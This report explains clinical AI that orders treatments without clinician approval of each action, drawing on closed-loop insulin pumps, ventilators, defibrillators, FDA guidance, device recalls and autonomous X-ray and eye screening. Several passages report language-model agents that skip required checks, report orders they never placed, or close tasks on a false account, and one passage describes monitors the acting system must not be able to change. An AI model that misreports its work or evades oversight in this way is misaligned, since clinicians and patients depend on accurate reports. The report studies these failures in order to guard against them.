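# Clinical AI that acts on alerts without approval of each action: safety cases, drift monitoring and audit

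## What it means for clinical AI to act on an alert without approval

Clinical decision support is software that reads a patient's record and alerts the people treating that patient. It may warn that two drugs interact, flag an abnormal laboratory result or estimate the risk of an infection. With most of these systems, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist reads the alert and decides what to do. A smaller group of systems can change a dose, place an order, renew a prescription or issue a report without a clinician approving that particular action.

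These systems work without per-action approval, the rule that a clinician must confirm each action before it takes effect. A hospital grants them bounded autonomy, which is permission to act without this approval, but only for listed actions, patients and conditions. The action limits are the written list, enforced by software, of what the system may do, for whom, how much and how often.

### One potassium result in two hospitals

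Nerves and heart muscle need blood potassium to stay within a narrow range, and results slightly below it are common. In *Point-of-care artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for dyskalemia*, a study of emergency departments, laboratory tests found low potassium in 21.0% of visits at an academic medical center and 17.7% at a community hospital. The results took about an hour at both hospitals.

Suppose a ward patient's potassium result comes back at 3.2 mmol/L, slightly low. (The patient and both hospitals in this example are invented, and nothing about them is clinical advice.) In the hospital where the system only notifies the doctor, a message appears when the doctor next opens the record. The doctor checks the patient's kidney function, whether a colleague has already ordered potassium, and whether the patient can swallow, then orders a dose. The doctor should also order a second blood test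 to see whether the dose worked. All of this depends on somebody reading the message and having time to act on it.

In the delegating hospital, the software runs the same checks against the record. It then orders one oral dose of potassium and a repeat test, but it is allowed to do this only when the potassium result is from 3.0 to 3.4 mmol/L. A nurse still gives the dose, but no clinician has decided that this patient should have it.

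Since May 2021, Nagoya City University Hospital in Japan has used a low-sodium alert that notifies doctors and leaves any action to them. The message advises the doctor to consult a kidney specialist "if necessary", recommends no test or treatment, and reappears until someone acknowledges it. *Changes in clinical practice patterns and outcomes of hyponatremia* (Murashima, Ono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of patients with severely low sodium who went untreated fell from 30.1% in the year before the alerts to 11.5% in the year after. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot rule out other causes, but the drop is large enough to suggest that notification alone does some good.

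The Nagoya hospital set its low-potassium alarm to go off only below 2.5, to keep doctors from tiring of alerts, so it would do nothing for the patient at 3.2. Notifications take up clinicians' attention, so a hospital has to limit them, and mild results are the obvious ones to leave out. Delegation removes that limit, but it also changes the consequences of an error. In the notifying hospital, a wrong alert wastes a minute of a doctor's time, and the usual failure is that nobody acts. In the delegating hospital, a wrong output becomes a dose, and the doctor who might have remembered that the patient's kidneys are failing never sees the order beforehand.

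### The parts of a closed loop

The delegating hospital has built a closed loop, a system that measures the patient, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for staff's judgment, though staff still draw the blood and hand over the tablet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates loops of this kind inside medical devices such as insulin pumps and ventilators. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes such a device as sensors, control algorithms and actuators connected by feedback from the sensors. The actuators deliver the drug, gas or energy.

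The potassium system has the same anatomy:

- The data feed plays the part of the sensor. It carries the potassium result, the kidney tests and the list of current medicines.
- A decision rule or model turns those data into a choice to treat or leave alone.
- The action is the order for a dose.
- The repeat measurement is the second blood test, whose result goes back into the data feed.

Each part can fail while the others work. The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for inaccurate sensors, for delays, for a delivered quantity that differs from the one the algorithm set, and for responses that vary between patients and from day to day. On a ward, a blood sample from an arm with a running drip may read falsely low, or nobody may carry out an order that the software counts as a dose given. Delay matters a good deal here because one cycle of the potassium loop takes hours, and in that time the patient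 may vomit, eat or start a new medicine.

The repeat measurement adds a complication that a one-off alert does not have, because it partly reflects the system's own dose. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, point out that software that keeps acting helps shape the patient's condition, which its next decision depends on. Their hypothetical example is a traveler on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests. An AI agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, reports that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may delete the only reminder that a test is due.

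A related difficulty is that the system's actions change the outcomes later used to judge it, a feedback effect that the technical literature calls performativity. If the system gives a dose to correct a patient's potassium and the level is normal the next morning, reviewers cannot tell from the record alone whether the dose was needed.

### From confirmation to delegation

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarizes Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, on which a level 5 system acts if the user approves, a level 6 system acts unless the user vetoes in time, and a level 10 system acts without informing anyone. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a shorter scale for clinical software, the clinical autonomy gradient. The last column below applies this gradient to the invented patient.

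| Level | Name | With a potassium of 3.2 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The record shows the result with a "low" flag |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A message suggests oral potassium, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares a complete order, which waits for the doctor's confirmation |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software places the order itself, within its action limits |
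| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the patient's potassium over time and adapts the plan as it goes |

Each level applies to one action within one workflow, so a single product can operate at several levels. A hospital might let the software order the repeat test on its own (A3) but require a signature for the dose (A2).

This report covers the step from A2 to A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary. Up to A2, someone gives explicit, informed authorization for the particular patient before the order goes out. At A3, people who had never met the patient gave the authorization earlier and in general terms. The designers must therefore have foreseen anything a clinician would have noticed at the bedside, or someone must catch it afterwards.

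A2 may give less protection than it appears to. FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without verifying it, and of complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because they trust it. A doctor confirming the sixtieth potassium order of the day may not be reading it. If doctors approve orders by reflex, a hospital that removes the approval step loses less protection than the scale implies. But this is equally a reason to fix A2, and Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, so A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

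Other papers set different limits on what AI may do without approval. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, sort clinical tasks into four tiers. Hospitals may conditionally delegate tasks such as follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders and the triage of stable outpatient referrals, while treatment selection stays with physicians. These examples are meant for local adaptation, but on a plain reading the AI could order the repeat potassium test, while its authority to change the dose would be contested. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, are more cautious and want explicit clinical approval for every high-impact decision. Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, divide the work by patient, with the AI acting alone on a defined subset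 of cases and supporting clinicians in the rest.

### Who is watching

Approving an action is different from watching it. At A2, a person approves each action (human-in-the-loop). At A3, a person may watch many actions without approving any of them (human-on-the-loop), or nobody may be watching.

Goodman and Morgan wrote *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026) in the month that Utah began a pilot of autonomous AI prescription renewals. They think "on the loop" sounds safer than it is. They say the supervisor is more like a school principal, who learns of trouble when a student turns up at the office, than a factory manager watching the floor. The AI has to recognize an unusual case and refer it to the supervisor, and they judge AI much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at passing medical exams.

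That objection applies to designs in which the acting software selects what its supervisor sees, but a hospital can use a different design. The delegating hospital has 60 eligible alerts a day, and its clinicians review a random 10% of the resulting orders, six a day, after the fact. Random selection does not depend on the software's ability to detect its own mistakes. However, nobody reviews the orders for the other 54 or so patients each day, so a hospital can have a human on the loop even though no human checks most patients' orders.

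A supervisory monitor, which is a separate software system, can do part of the work of overseeing the acting system. It can raise an alarm or withdraw the acting system's permission to act. In their paper on long-running agents, Liu and Liu write that the acting system must not be able to change the monitor's thresholds or its own permissions.

### Rules, trained models and language-model agents

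The decision step in the loop can be any of three kinds of software, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed control algorithm follows instructions that people wrote down. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its test tasks, a rule to order 10 milliequivalents of oral potassium for every 0.1 mmol/L below the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, a reading of 3.2 always produces an order for 30 milliequivalents. Such a rule fails when the patient differs from the one its designers had in mind, or when it relies on a single measurement where a clinician would assess the whole person. The fault is at least traceable, because the rule fails the same way each time.

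A predictive model learns a statistical relationship from past patients. The emergency-department study tested one that estimates potassium from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. At the academic center, the estimate was ready about 43 minutes before the laboratory's result. But the model put only 12.4% of visits at or below 3.5 mmol/L, while the laboratory found low potassium in 21.0%. The investigators attribute the narrower spread of the model's values to its conservative predictions, and a clinician can't detect that narrowing from an individual estimate. Pan and colleagues describe another weakness, distribution shift, in which performance falls because patients, settings or data patterns differ from those in training.

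A language-model agent is a large language model that can use tools. It reads an instruction, looks things up in the electronic health record, and writes orders. One task in the MedAgentBench benchmark is to check a patient's latest potassium level and order replacement potassium if it is low, which is very close to the invented example. The best model in January 2025 completed 69.67% of the benchmark's 300 tasks. *Medmarks* (2026) gives 91% for GPT-4.1, and 98% after developers added a memory component. If the same 2% failure rate applied to 60 orders a day, the agent would fail more than once a day on average, though some benchmark failures are harmless.

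The kinds of mistake matter as much as the rate. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested two freely downloadable models on MedAgentBench with extra potassium and magnesium tasks. Of 1,260 runs, 25% broke at least one checking rule. Most often the agent had skipped a laboratory check, placed a wrong order, or reported an order that it never submitted, which neither a fixed rule nor a predictive model would do. Benchmark scores can miss such faults. When Ghafouri deleted the required laboratory check from 38 correct runs, the benchmark's own grader passed all 38.

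Stronger models make subtler errors. In one task from *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on longer assignments in health records, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the right records for a woman with one form of adrenal insufficiency but confidently reclassified her illness as another form. It then recommended a drug she did not need, which can lower potassium. The best system in the test succeeded on 46% of tasks.

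Designers can combine the three. An agent might read the notes and propose an order, for example. The order then has to pass an execution gate, which is a check outside the AI model that blocks any action not within the action limits. A gate with a written dose ceiling will stop a tenfold overdose from any source, but not a permitted dose for a patient whose illness the agent has misread.

### What takes the place of approval

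Hospitals want to let AI act without approval because they are short of staff, alerts outnumber what staff can attend to, and treatment is delayed when staff are busy. In *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset*, orders for electrolyte replacement clustered around 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., a pattern that matched shift changes better than patients' needs. The fear is that one faulty rule or model will repeat its mistake across every eligible patient before anybody notices.

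*Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found that the evidence consists mostly of technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. According to *AMA* (Bruce, 2026), the American Medical Association holds that agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence.

A clinician who approves each action provides a second check on the patient, has a chance to notice if the software has started to go wrong, and signs the order. Without that approval, a hospital has to arrange for each of these separately.

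| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place | Why should anyone believe this is safe enough here? |
| Hazard log | The living record of what could harm patients, how likely and severe each harm is, and what controls it | What could go wrong, and what prevents it? |
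| Shadow mode | Running the system on live patients' data and recording its proposed actions without carrying them out | What would it have done? |
| Drift | A change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the truth, that can make the model perform worse | Do last year's test results still hold? |
| Fallback state | The predefined safe condition a system enters when staff can no longer rely on it | What happens when it stops? |
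| Audit trail | A time-stamped, tamper-evident record from which a reviewer can reconstruct each action and its reasons | What did it do to this patient, and why? |
| Model governance | The named owners, approvals, version control and review rules under which a hospital runs and changes a model | Who answers for it, and who may change it? |

In the interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse welcomed the idea of software that coordinates next steps but still wanted to know what it had done. Liu and Liu propose that developers supply the evidence about each model and version, and that health systems take responsibility for the safety case of their own deployment, because supervision and rescue depend on local staff and services.

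## What closed-loop medical devices have shown

Medical devices have treated patients without approval of each action for decades, though not by using hospital records. Implanted defibrillators shock the heart, ventilators change their own settings, and insulin pumps adjust the dose while the wearer sleeps. Nobody could approve each of these actions, because a defibrillator has seconds to respond and a pump that recalculates the insulin dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day.

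### How an insulin pump closes the loop

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. If they take too little, their glucose rises, which damages blood vessels over years and can quickly lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia (low glucose), which can cause confusion, seizures or death.

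Leicester Diabetes Centre's *Hybrid closed‑loop technology outperforms traditional insulin pump therapy, Leicester analysis shows* describes a halfway device, a pump with a glucose sensor that issues alerts while the user still makes most of the insulin decisions. That is the notifying hospital on a small scale. Automated insulin delivery goes further and runs a cycle:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. It samples the fluid between cells, so its readings trail the blood by some minutes.
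2. An algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, using recent readings and the insulin that is still working in the body.
3. The algorithm compares the prediction with a target and raises or lowers the pump's background flow. Some systems also give small correction doses.
4. If the prediction falls too low, the pump reduces or suspends insulin.
5. The next readings show what happened, and the cycle starts again.

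If glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL every minute, a straight-line forecast puts it at 60 in half an hour. That is below the usual lower limit of 70, so the pump stops insulin even though the current reading is fine. It has to act early because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours and the pump cannot remove it.

Commercial algorithms use more detailed models than a straight line. The CamAPS FX system learns how much insulin a child needs each day and how that need changes with the time of day, according to Professor Hovorka, who tested it in children aged one to seven (NIHR Cambridge BRC, *Artificial pancreas proves ‘life-changing’ for very young children with type 1 diabetes*, 2022).

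Most of these systems are hybrid closed loops, in which the user still announces meals and takes insulin for them, because food raises glucose faster than insulin under the skin can lower it. A fully closed loop doesn't require the user to do either. In January 2026, the manufacturer CamDiab announced European-style approval for what it calls the first commercial fully closed-loop algorithm, according to Health Tech Digital's *Approval granted for world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026).

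### What the insulin trials found

Most trials report time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 46 randomized trials with 4,113 participants. Compared with an ordinary pump, hybrid systems raised time in range by 19.7 percentage points, or nearly five hours a day, and more advanced hybrids by 24.1 points.

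The size of that gain is less certain than its direction. Of the 46 trials, 31 had fewer than 100 participants and most had some industry support, and the pattern of results suggested that less favorable trials had gone unpublished. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a separate analysis of seven trials of one product, found a gain of 11.75 points. Low glucose is the more immediate danger, and neither analysis showed convincingly that automation reduces the time patients spend at low levels. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues rated that evidence as very uncertain, and the second analysis found no clear daytime reduction.

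Automated insulin delivery has also helped people with type 2 diabetes and pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, assigned 319 adults to automated delivery or their existing method, and gave everyone a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two to three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and 0.3 without it. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes insulin pumps, funded the trial. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025) used the stricter range of 63 to 140 mg/dL that doctors aim for in pregnancy. In the main analysis, which covered 88 of the 91 randomized women, those with a closed loop spent 65.4% of the time in that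 range, compared with 50.3% for those with standard care.

Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, tested how much these results depend on users announcing their meals. They had 73 adults use an open-source system for 12 weeks, then told half of them to stop announcing meals, which left the hardest part of the job to the system. After another 12 weeks, time in range was 66% in that group and 69% in the other. The adjusted difference was small, at 2.2 percentage points, but the trial had too few participants to exclude a loss of about 6.

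Severe hypoglycemia was rare in all of these trials, which is reassuring but makes the two arms hard to compare. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery in People With Type 2*, found two cases among 714 adults in nine trials, both in patients using automated delivery. With so few cases and such short follow-up, these trials cannot show whether automation raises the risk. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of 26 adults on dialysis in which the one severe episode came during the closed-loop period but while the algorithm was not running, so patients who have come to rely on a loop may be at most risk when it stops.

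The evidence most relevant to this report comes from hospital patients. *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals* (Olsen, Liarakos and colleagues, 2026) found that patients had less high glucose with automated delivery and no increase in low glucose. Few of the trials it covered reported clinical outcomes, so it is still unclear whether the patients recovered any better.

### Ventilators and oxygen

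A mechanical ventilator breathes for a patient who can't, and intensive care staff adjust it many times a day. The INTELLiVENT-ASV system makes these adjustments itself. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, the system measures the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and the oxygen saturation of the blood. It uses the carbon dioxide reading to set how much air the patient receives, choosing the combination of breath size and rate that takes the least work. It uses the oxygen reading to set the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It also gradually withdraws support to test whether the patient is ready to breathe alone, and restores it if breathing falters.

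*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports ACTiVE, a randomized trial of this system in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The investigators randomized 1,514 adults and analyzed 1,201, excluding the others mostly because they could not obtain written consent. The main outcome was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Death rates at 28 days were also nearly equal, at 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without.

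Automation did improve the ventilator settings. Among the 13% of patients with enough data, those in the automated group were less likely to be in a range the investigators had defined as critical (26.9% against 45.0%). Severe low oxygen was also less common (16.0% against 21.1%), as were rescue treatments such as turning the patient face down (14.4% against 20.3%). The last two differences were no longer statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

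The machine kept its measurements closer to target, but patients did not come off the ventilator sooner. One explanation is that the comparison group was hard to beat, because its staff followed strict protocols in well-funded units with an interest in ventilation. Automation would still be useful if it matched their results with less staff effort, but the trial did not establish that it saves work. The invented potassium system (which is not clinical advice) could also hit its target without improving patients' outcomes, and a normal result would not rule that out.

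Automatic oxygen control in newborns shows how much a closed-loop device can depend on its sensor. Staff cannot continuously sample a baby's arterial blood to measure its oxygen saturation, so the controller relies on a pulse oximeter, a light sensor on the skin. Oximeters can become less accurate at low saturations, so FDA asks manufacturers to establish how closely the readings match arterial saturation across the babies who will use the device. ACTiVE dealt with a similar weakness by excluding adults whose oximeter readings would be unreliable, for instance after carbon monoxide poisoning.

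### Anesthesia and blood pressure

Closed-loop anesthesia systems adjust an anesthetic drug according to the patient's brain waves, or an anesthetic gas according to its concentration in exhaled breath. Brain-wave sensors pick up interference from surgical equipment, and muscle relaxants and other drugs can distort the reading, so the controller may misjudge how deeply the patient is asleep. Patients also need different handling as they lose consciousness, during the operation and as they wake. A manufacturer may build a separate algorithm for each phase, and must then make sure that switching between them does not disturb the dose.

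Blood-pressure systems work the same way, changing the infusion rate of fluids or of drugs that tighten or relax blood vessels. They can interact with closed-loop anesthesia because anesthetics lower blood pressure. If the anesthesia loop gives more drug, the pressure loop will respond to the fall in pressure, and each may keep reacting to the other. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to study loops together if staff may use them together.

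A working loop can also hide a patient's decline. Falling blood pressure normally sets off an alarm, but if a controller keeps the pressure steady by giving more and more drug, the alarm stays silent while the patient gets worse. FDA's answer is to have the device display how much treatment it has been giving as well as the measurement it controls. A hospital could do the same for potassium. A patient who keeps qualifying for another dose is losing potassium somewhere, and the series of orders may show that before any single result does.

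### What defibrillators taught about acting less

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and treats it when the rhythm appears lethal. It may first try antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small electrical pulses, or it may deliver a painful shock. A therapy is inappropriate if the rhythm did not need it.

For years doctors programmed implantable defibrillators to respond quickly. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* (AbuBaha, Barqawi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trials that changed this. In MADIT-RIT, investigators randomized 1,500 patients to conventional settings, to settings that treated only faster heart rates, or to settings that waited longer before treating. About 20% of patients with conventional settings received an inappropriate therapy, compared with roughly 4% with either alternative. Patients whose devices treated only faster rates were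 also about half as likely to die during the trial as those with conventional settings.

The ADVANCE III trial, with 1,902 patients, changed only how long a defibrillator monitored a fast heart rhythm before acting. The standard setting triggered treatment when 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were too fast, while the alternative required 30 of the last 40. With the longer wait, inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years, with no rise in fainting or death. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, and the longer wait gave them time to do so.

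AbuBaha and colleagues conclude that automation should favor protection over speed. That is sound for defibrillators, but it can't be a general rule, because the right delay depends on how often the problem resolves on its own and how much harm waiting causes. The finding that applies more widely is that investigators learned the thresholds were wrong only by randomizing patients to different ones, even though the devices were approved, widely used and detecting problems as designed.

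### Where the loops have failed

Recalls show what goes wrong outside trials. The FDA sorts them into three classes, with Class I the most serious. Manufacturers reported the cases counted below, usually without the number of people exposed, so the counts do not give a failure rate.

In November 2025, Abbott wrote to customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors that read lower than the true value. By January 7, 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to FDA's Class I recall notice, *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The notice describes people who trusted the low readings and then ate too much carbohydrate or skipped insulin. It does not attribute the injuries to closed-loop pumps, but a pump that received the same false readings would also cut insulin. Frequent measurement would not help, because the next reading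 would also be too low.

According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a defect in some versions of the algorithm's software for Tandem's t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose, which could cause hypoglycemia. The defect affected pumps paired with one sensor model, the Dexcom G7. The FDA classified the recall as Class II.

In March 2026, Insulet recalled certain Omnipod 5 pods, the wearable pumps in its automated insulin system. Insulet said a small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the pod instead of reaching the body. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* classes the recall as the most serious type. By May 20, the company had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths from the problem, according to Webull.

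The Omnipod system does not detect insulin leaks, but a leak may trigger one of its alerts. According to the FDA, this alert goes off when glucose stays high and automated delivery has reached its limit. Until then, the algorithm increases insulin delivery as glucose rises, and some of the extra insulin leaks away too. The increase partly compensates for the leak, which delays its discovery.

All of Medtronic's MiniMed pumps have a simpler fault. Gravity affects the flow of insulin, so a pump can deliver too much when it is above the point where the tube enters the body and too little when it is below. The dose can therefore be wrong even if the algorithm is flawless. RegDataLab's *Z-1741-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) lists 453,144 MiniMed 780G pumps in the recall.

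### What FDA asks of manufacturers

FDA's September 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices is advisory, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways. It starts with hazards, grouping them by patient, device and user. Manufacturers should account for the effects of other drugs, meals and disease on the patient, and state where the device departs from accepted care. Device hazards include lost connections, cyberattacks and another company's changes to a component. FDA is also concerned that users will lose track of the patient's condition, or lose the skill to take over, when a machine does the work every day.

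From there the agency goes through the parts of the loop:

- **Sensor checks.** A sensor that is accurate enough to inform a clinician may not be accurate enough to drive a controller. The manufacturer should measure its error, delay and loss of calibration over time, and decide what the algorithm does when the signal is poor or missing.
- **Limits on treatment.** The device should have upper and lower bounds, a limit on how fast the dose can change, and a running total that includes treatment the body has not yet responded to. An oxygen controller, for instance, should never go below 21%, the concentration in ordinary air.
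- **Fallback state.** If the sensor disconnects, an infusion device might continue at a preset rate while it calls for help. The design has to allow for the time staff need to respond, and must not get in their way when they take over.
- **User interface.** Staff should be able to see which mode the device is in, why it changed, and when it is close to its limits, such as when it has given the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target.
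- **Data logging.** The record should cover settings, changes of mode, adjustments and clinicians' interventions, in enough detail for an investigator to find the cause of a failure.

The safe fallback depends on the treatment. Stopping is reasonable for the potassium system because the patient returns to ordinary care, but stopping the drug for a patient under anesthesia would be dangerous.

If a manufacturer relies on a person to step in when something goes wrong, FDA wants test results showing that people do so. It also suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience complacency and automation failures. Few hospitals offer such sessions for the software in their record systems.

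Much of the testing can be done on simulated patients, which are mathematical models of how a body responds to the treatment. A manufacturer can test thousands of them with sensor faults, drug interactions and unusual physiology that no trial could ethically produce. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device treats a simulated patient in real time. FDA expects the model used for testing to be generally different from the one used to design the controller. If they were the same, the test would not reveal a wrong assumption about the body that had been built into the controller. FDA also wants manufacturers to check the test model against data that wasn't used to build it.

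The guidance "is not intended to provide specific recommendations" on machine learning, and FDA invites manufacturers who use it to discuss their plans with the agency. FDA does ask them to describe the model, how they trained it, and whether the training data represent the intended patients. The guidance does not cover how to set limits for a model that keeps learning, or how to test one whose errors nobody can trace to a rule.

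### The companion standard, IEC 60601-1-10

FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10 for much of the engineering detail. This International Electrotechnical Commission standard covers the development of physiologic closed-loop controllers and belongs to a family of safety standards for electrical medical equipment. Its clauses cover usability, alarms, logging, fallback and the analysis of disturbances, which are outside events that move the patient's measurement away from its target.

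The standard also gives engineers a shared set of measures for a controller's behavior. For an insulin pump they would be:

| Measure | Meaning for an insulin pump |
|---|---|
| Response time | How soon glucose starts to move after the controller changes the dose |
| Settling time | How long glucose takes to stay close to the target |
| Relative overshoot | How far glucose goes past the target before coming back |
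| Steady-state deviation | The gap that remains once glucose has settled |
| Tracking error | How far glucose strays from the target as conditions change |

A manufacturer sets acceptable values for such measures and must meet them under normal and worst-case conditions. Hospitals could do the same for software that acts on records, but they would first need readings frequent enough to calculate the measures. For example, if potassium is measured only twice a day, nobody can tell how far it overshot between results.

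### How far the comparison goes

Automating insulin pumps became manageable because glucose is the one main variable and has an agreed target, new readings arrive within minutes, and decades of research describe how insulin changes glucose. The response to a dose varies from person to person, but engineers know it well enough to simulate.

The invented potassium system is about as close to this as hospital software gets, and it already differs in most respects.

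| | Insulin pump | Invented potassium system |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Dedicated sensor, every few minutes | Laboratory test, hours apart |
| Data about the patient | Mainly glucose and past insulin doses | Kidney function, medicines and other entries that may be old or missing |
| Dose | The pump infuses it and logs the amount | A nurse gives it, later or not at all |
| Next decision | Uses the response to the last few doses | May come before the last dose has taken effect |
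| Nearest observer | The wearer or a parent | Ward staff caring for many patients |

Some of these differences favor the hospital. A laboratory potassium test is more accurate than a glucose sensor under the skin, which gives only an approximation. The slower pace also leaves time to cancel a bad order before the nurse gives the tablet. The system can order only one dose before the repeat test, so a single error stays small, while a pump with a faulty sensor can keep misdosing all night.

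The data are a bigger problem. A pump's sensor is attached to the patient, but a hospital record is a collection of entries that people made for other purposes. If a note of kidney failure is missing, the patient's kidneys look healthy to the software. A manufacturer also can't easily build a simulated patient for testing, because it would have to simulate the record as well, including late results, duplicate orders and doses that the patient took at home and nobody wrote down. The difficulty grows with the complexity of the task. Software that adjusts heart-failure drugs has to balance blood pressure, kidney function and potassium at once, and a change that improves one can worsen another.

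The devices also had attentive people around them. Someone wearing an insulin pump can feel hypoglycemia coming on, smell insulin leaking from a pod, and check an odd reading with a finger-prick test. Ventilated patients in ACTiVE were in intensive care, where clinicians could override the machine's targets at any time. By contrast, a ward patient with mildly low potassium usually feels nothing and may not know that software ordered their potassium tablet.

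## Where AI software has been allowed to act alone

Outside closed-loop medical devices, AI software has been allowed to act without approval of each action in two main kinds of work: reading medical images and issuing results that no clinician has checked, and renewing prescriptions. Image reading has the longer record. Prescription renewal by AI began in Utah in January 2026, and at last report a doctor was still approving every renewal.

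### Eye screening and skin lesions

Diabetes can damage the retina long before sight fails, so people with diabetes need regular photographs of it. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that reads these photographs in a primary care clinic with no eye specialist involved. If the pictures are good enough to read, the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

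The trial behind that decision, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of the cases of more than mild disease, missing roughly one in eight, and correctly cleared about 90% of the people without it. This miss rate is less alarming than it would be for a disease that kills quickly, because diabetic eye disease usually advances slowly and next year's photograph offers another chance to find it, provided the patient comes back.

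Assessing skin cancer leaves less room for error, because a patient the software discharges may have no further appointment. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service in England, conditionally recommended using the DERM software for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. Staff photograph a suspicious mole or patch through a magnifying lens, and DERM assesses whether it looks like cancer. The aim is to let patients with harmless lesions leave the urgent cancer pathway without waiting for a dermatologist.

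Accuracy figures for this kind of triage can mislead. If 2 in every 100 referred lesions were melanoma, software that discharged everybody would be right 98% of the time. The more useful figure is the share of patients with melanoma whom the software discharges, and hospitals can measure it only if they follow up discharged patients.

### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and software that could report the normal ones would free radiologists to read the rest. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the UK could allow this. The company Oxipit holds a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that autonomously reports X-rays with no abnormality. The mark permits this use but does not show how many hospitals use the software without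 a radiologist. Autonomous reporting would currently be illegal in the UK because the regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report.

Setting the software to miss less disease also reduces the work it saves. In studies, software set up for autonomous use flagged more than 99% of abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) but recognized only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays as normal (its specificity). It passed the other normal X-rays to a radiologist.

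If a hospital took 1,000 chest X-rays and 400 were abnormal, software with 99% sensitivity would wrongly clear four of the abnormal ones. It would correctly clear between 168 and 402 of the 600 normal ones, leaving radiologists roughly 600 to 830 X-rays to read. Radiologists miss abnormalities too, so the four errors are not automatically a reason to refuse the software. Nash and colleagues want autonomous software to meet at least the standards required of human reporters.

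There is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, which affects all of these figures. One study used "normal" only for X-rays with no abnormal findings, not even long-standing changes, and "unremarkable" for those with minor findings that did not matter. The same software can clear more X-rays if its developer counts unremarkable ones as normal.

Even when software correctly reads an X-ray as normal, the patient may still need a CT scan, for example if they are a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. A radiologist who reads the referral can recommend the scan, but software that looks only at the image cannot. Some studies have also found that the software is less sensitive in patients from minority ethnic groups, which an average figure can hide.

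Removing the normal X-rays would leave radiologists with more difficult cases. With fewer normal images for comparison, they might become less sure of what normal looks like, and trainees would get less practice at recognising it. Hospitals would also lose the routine audits that compare one radiologist's report with another's, so they would need a new way to detect drift. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

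### How the Utah renewal pilot works

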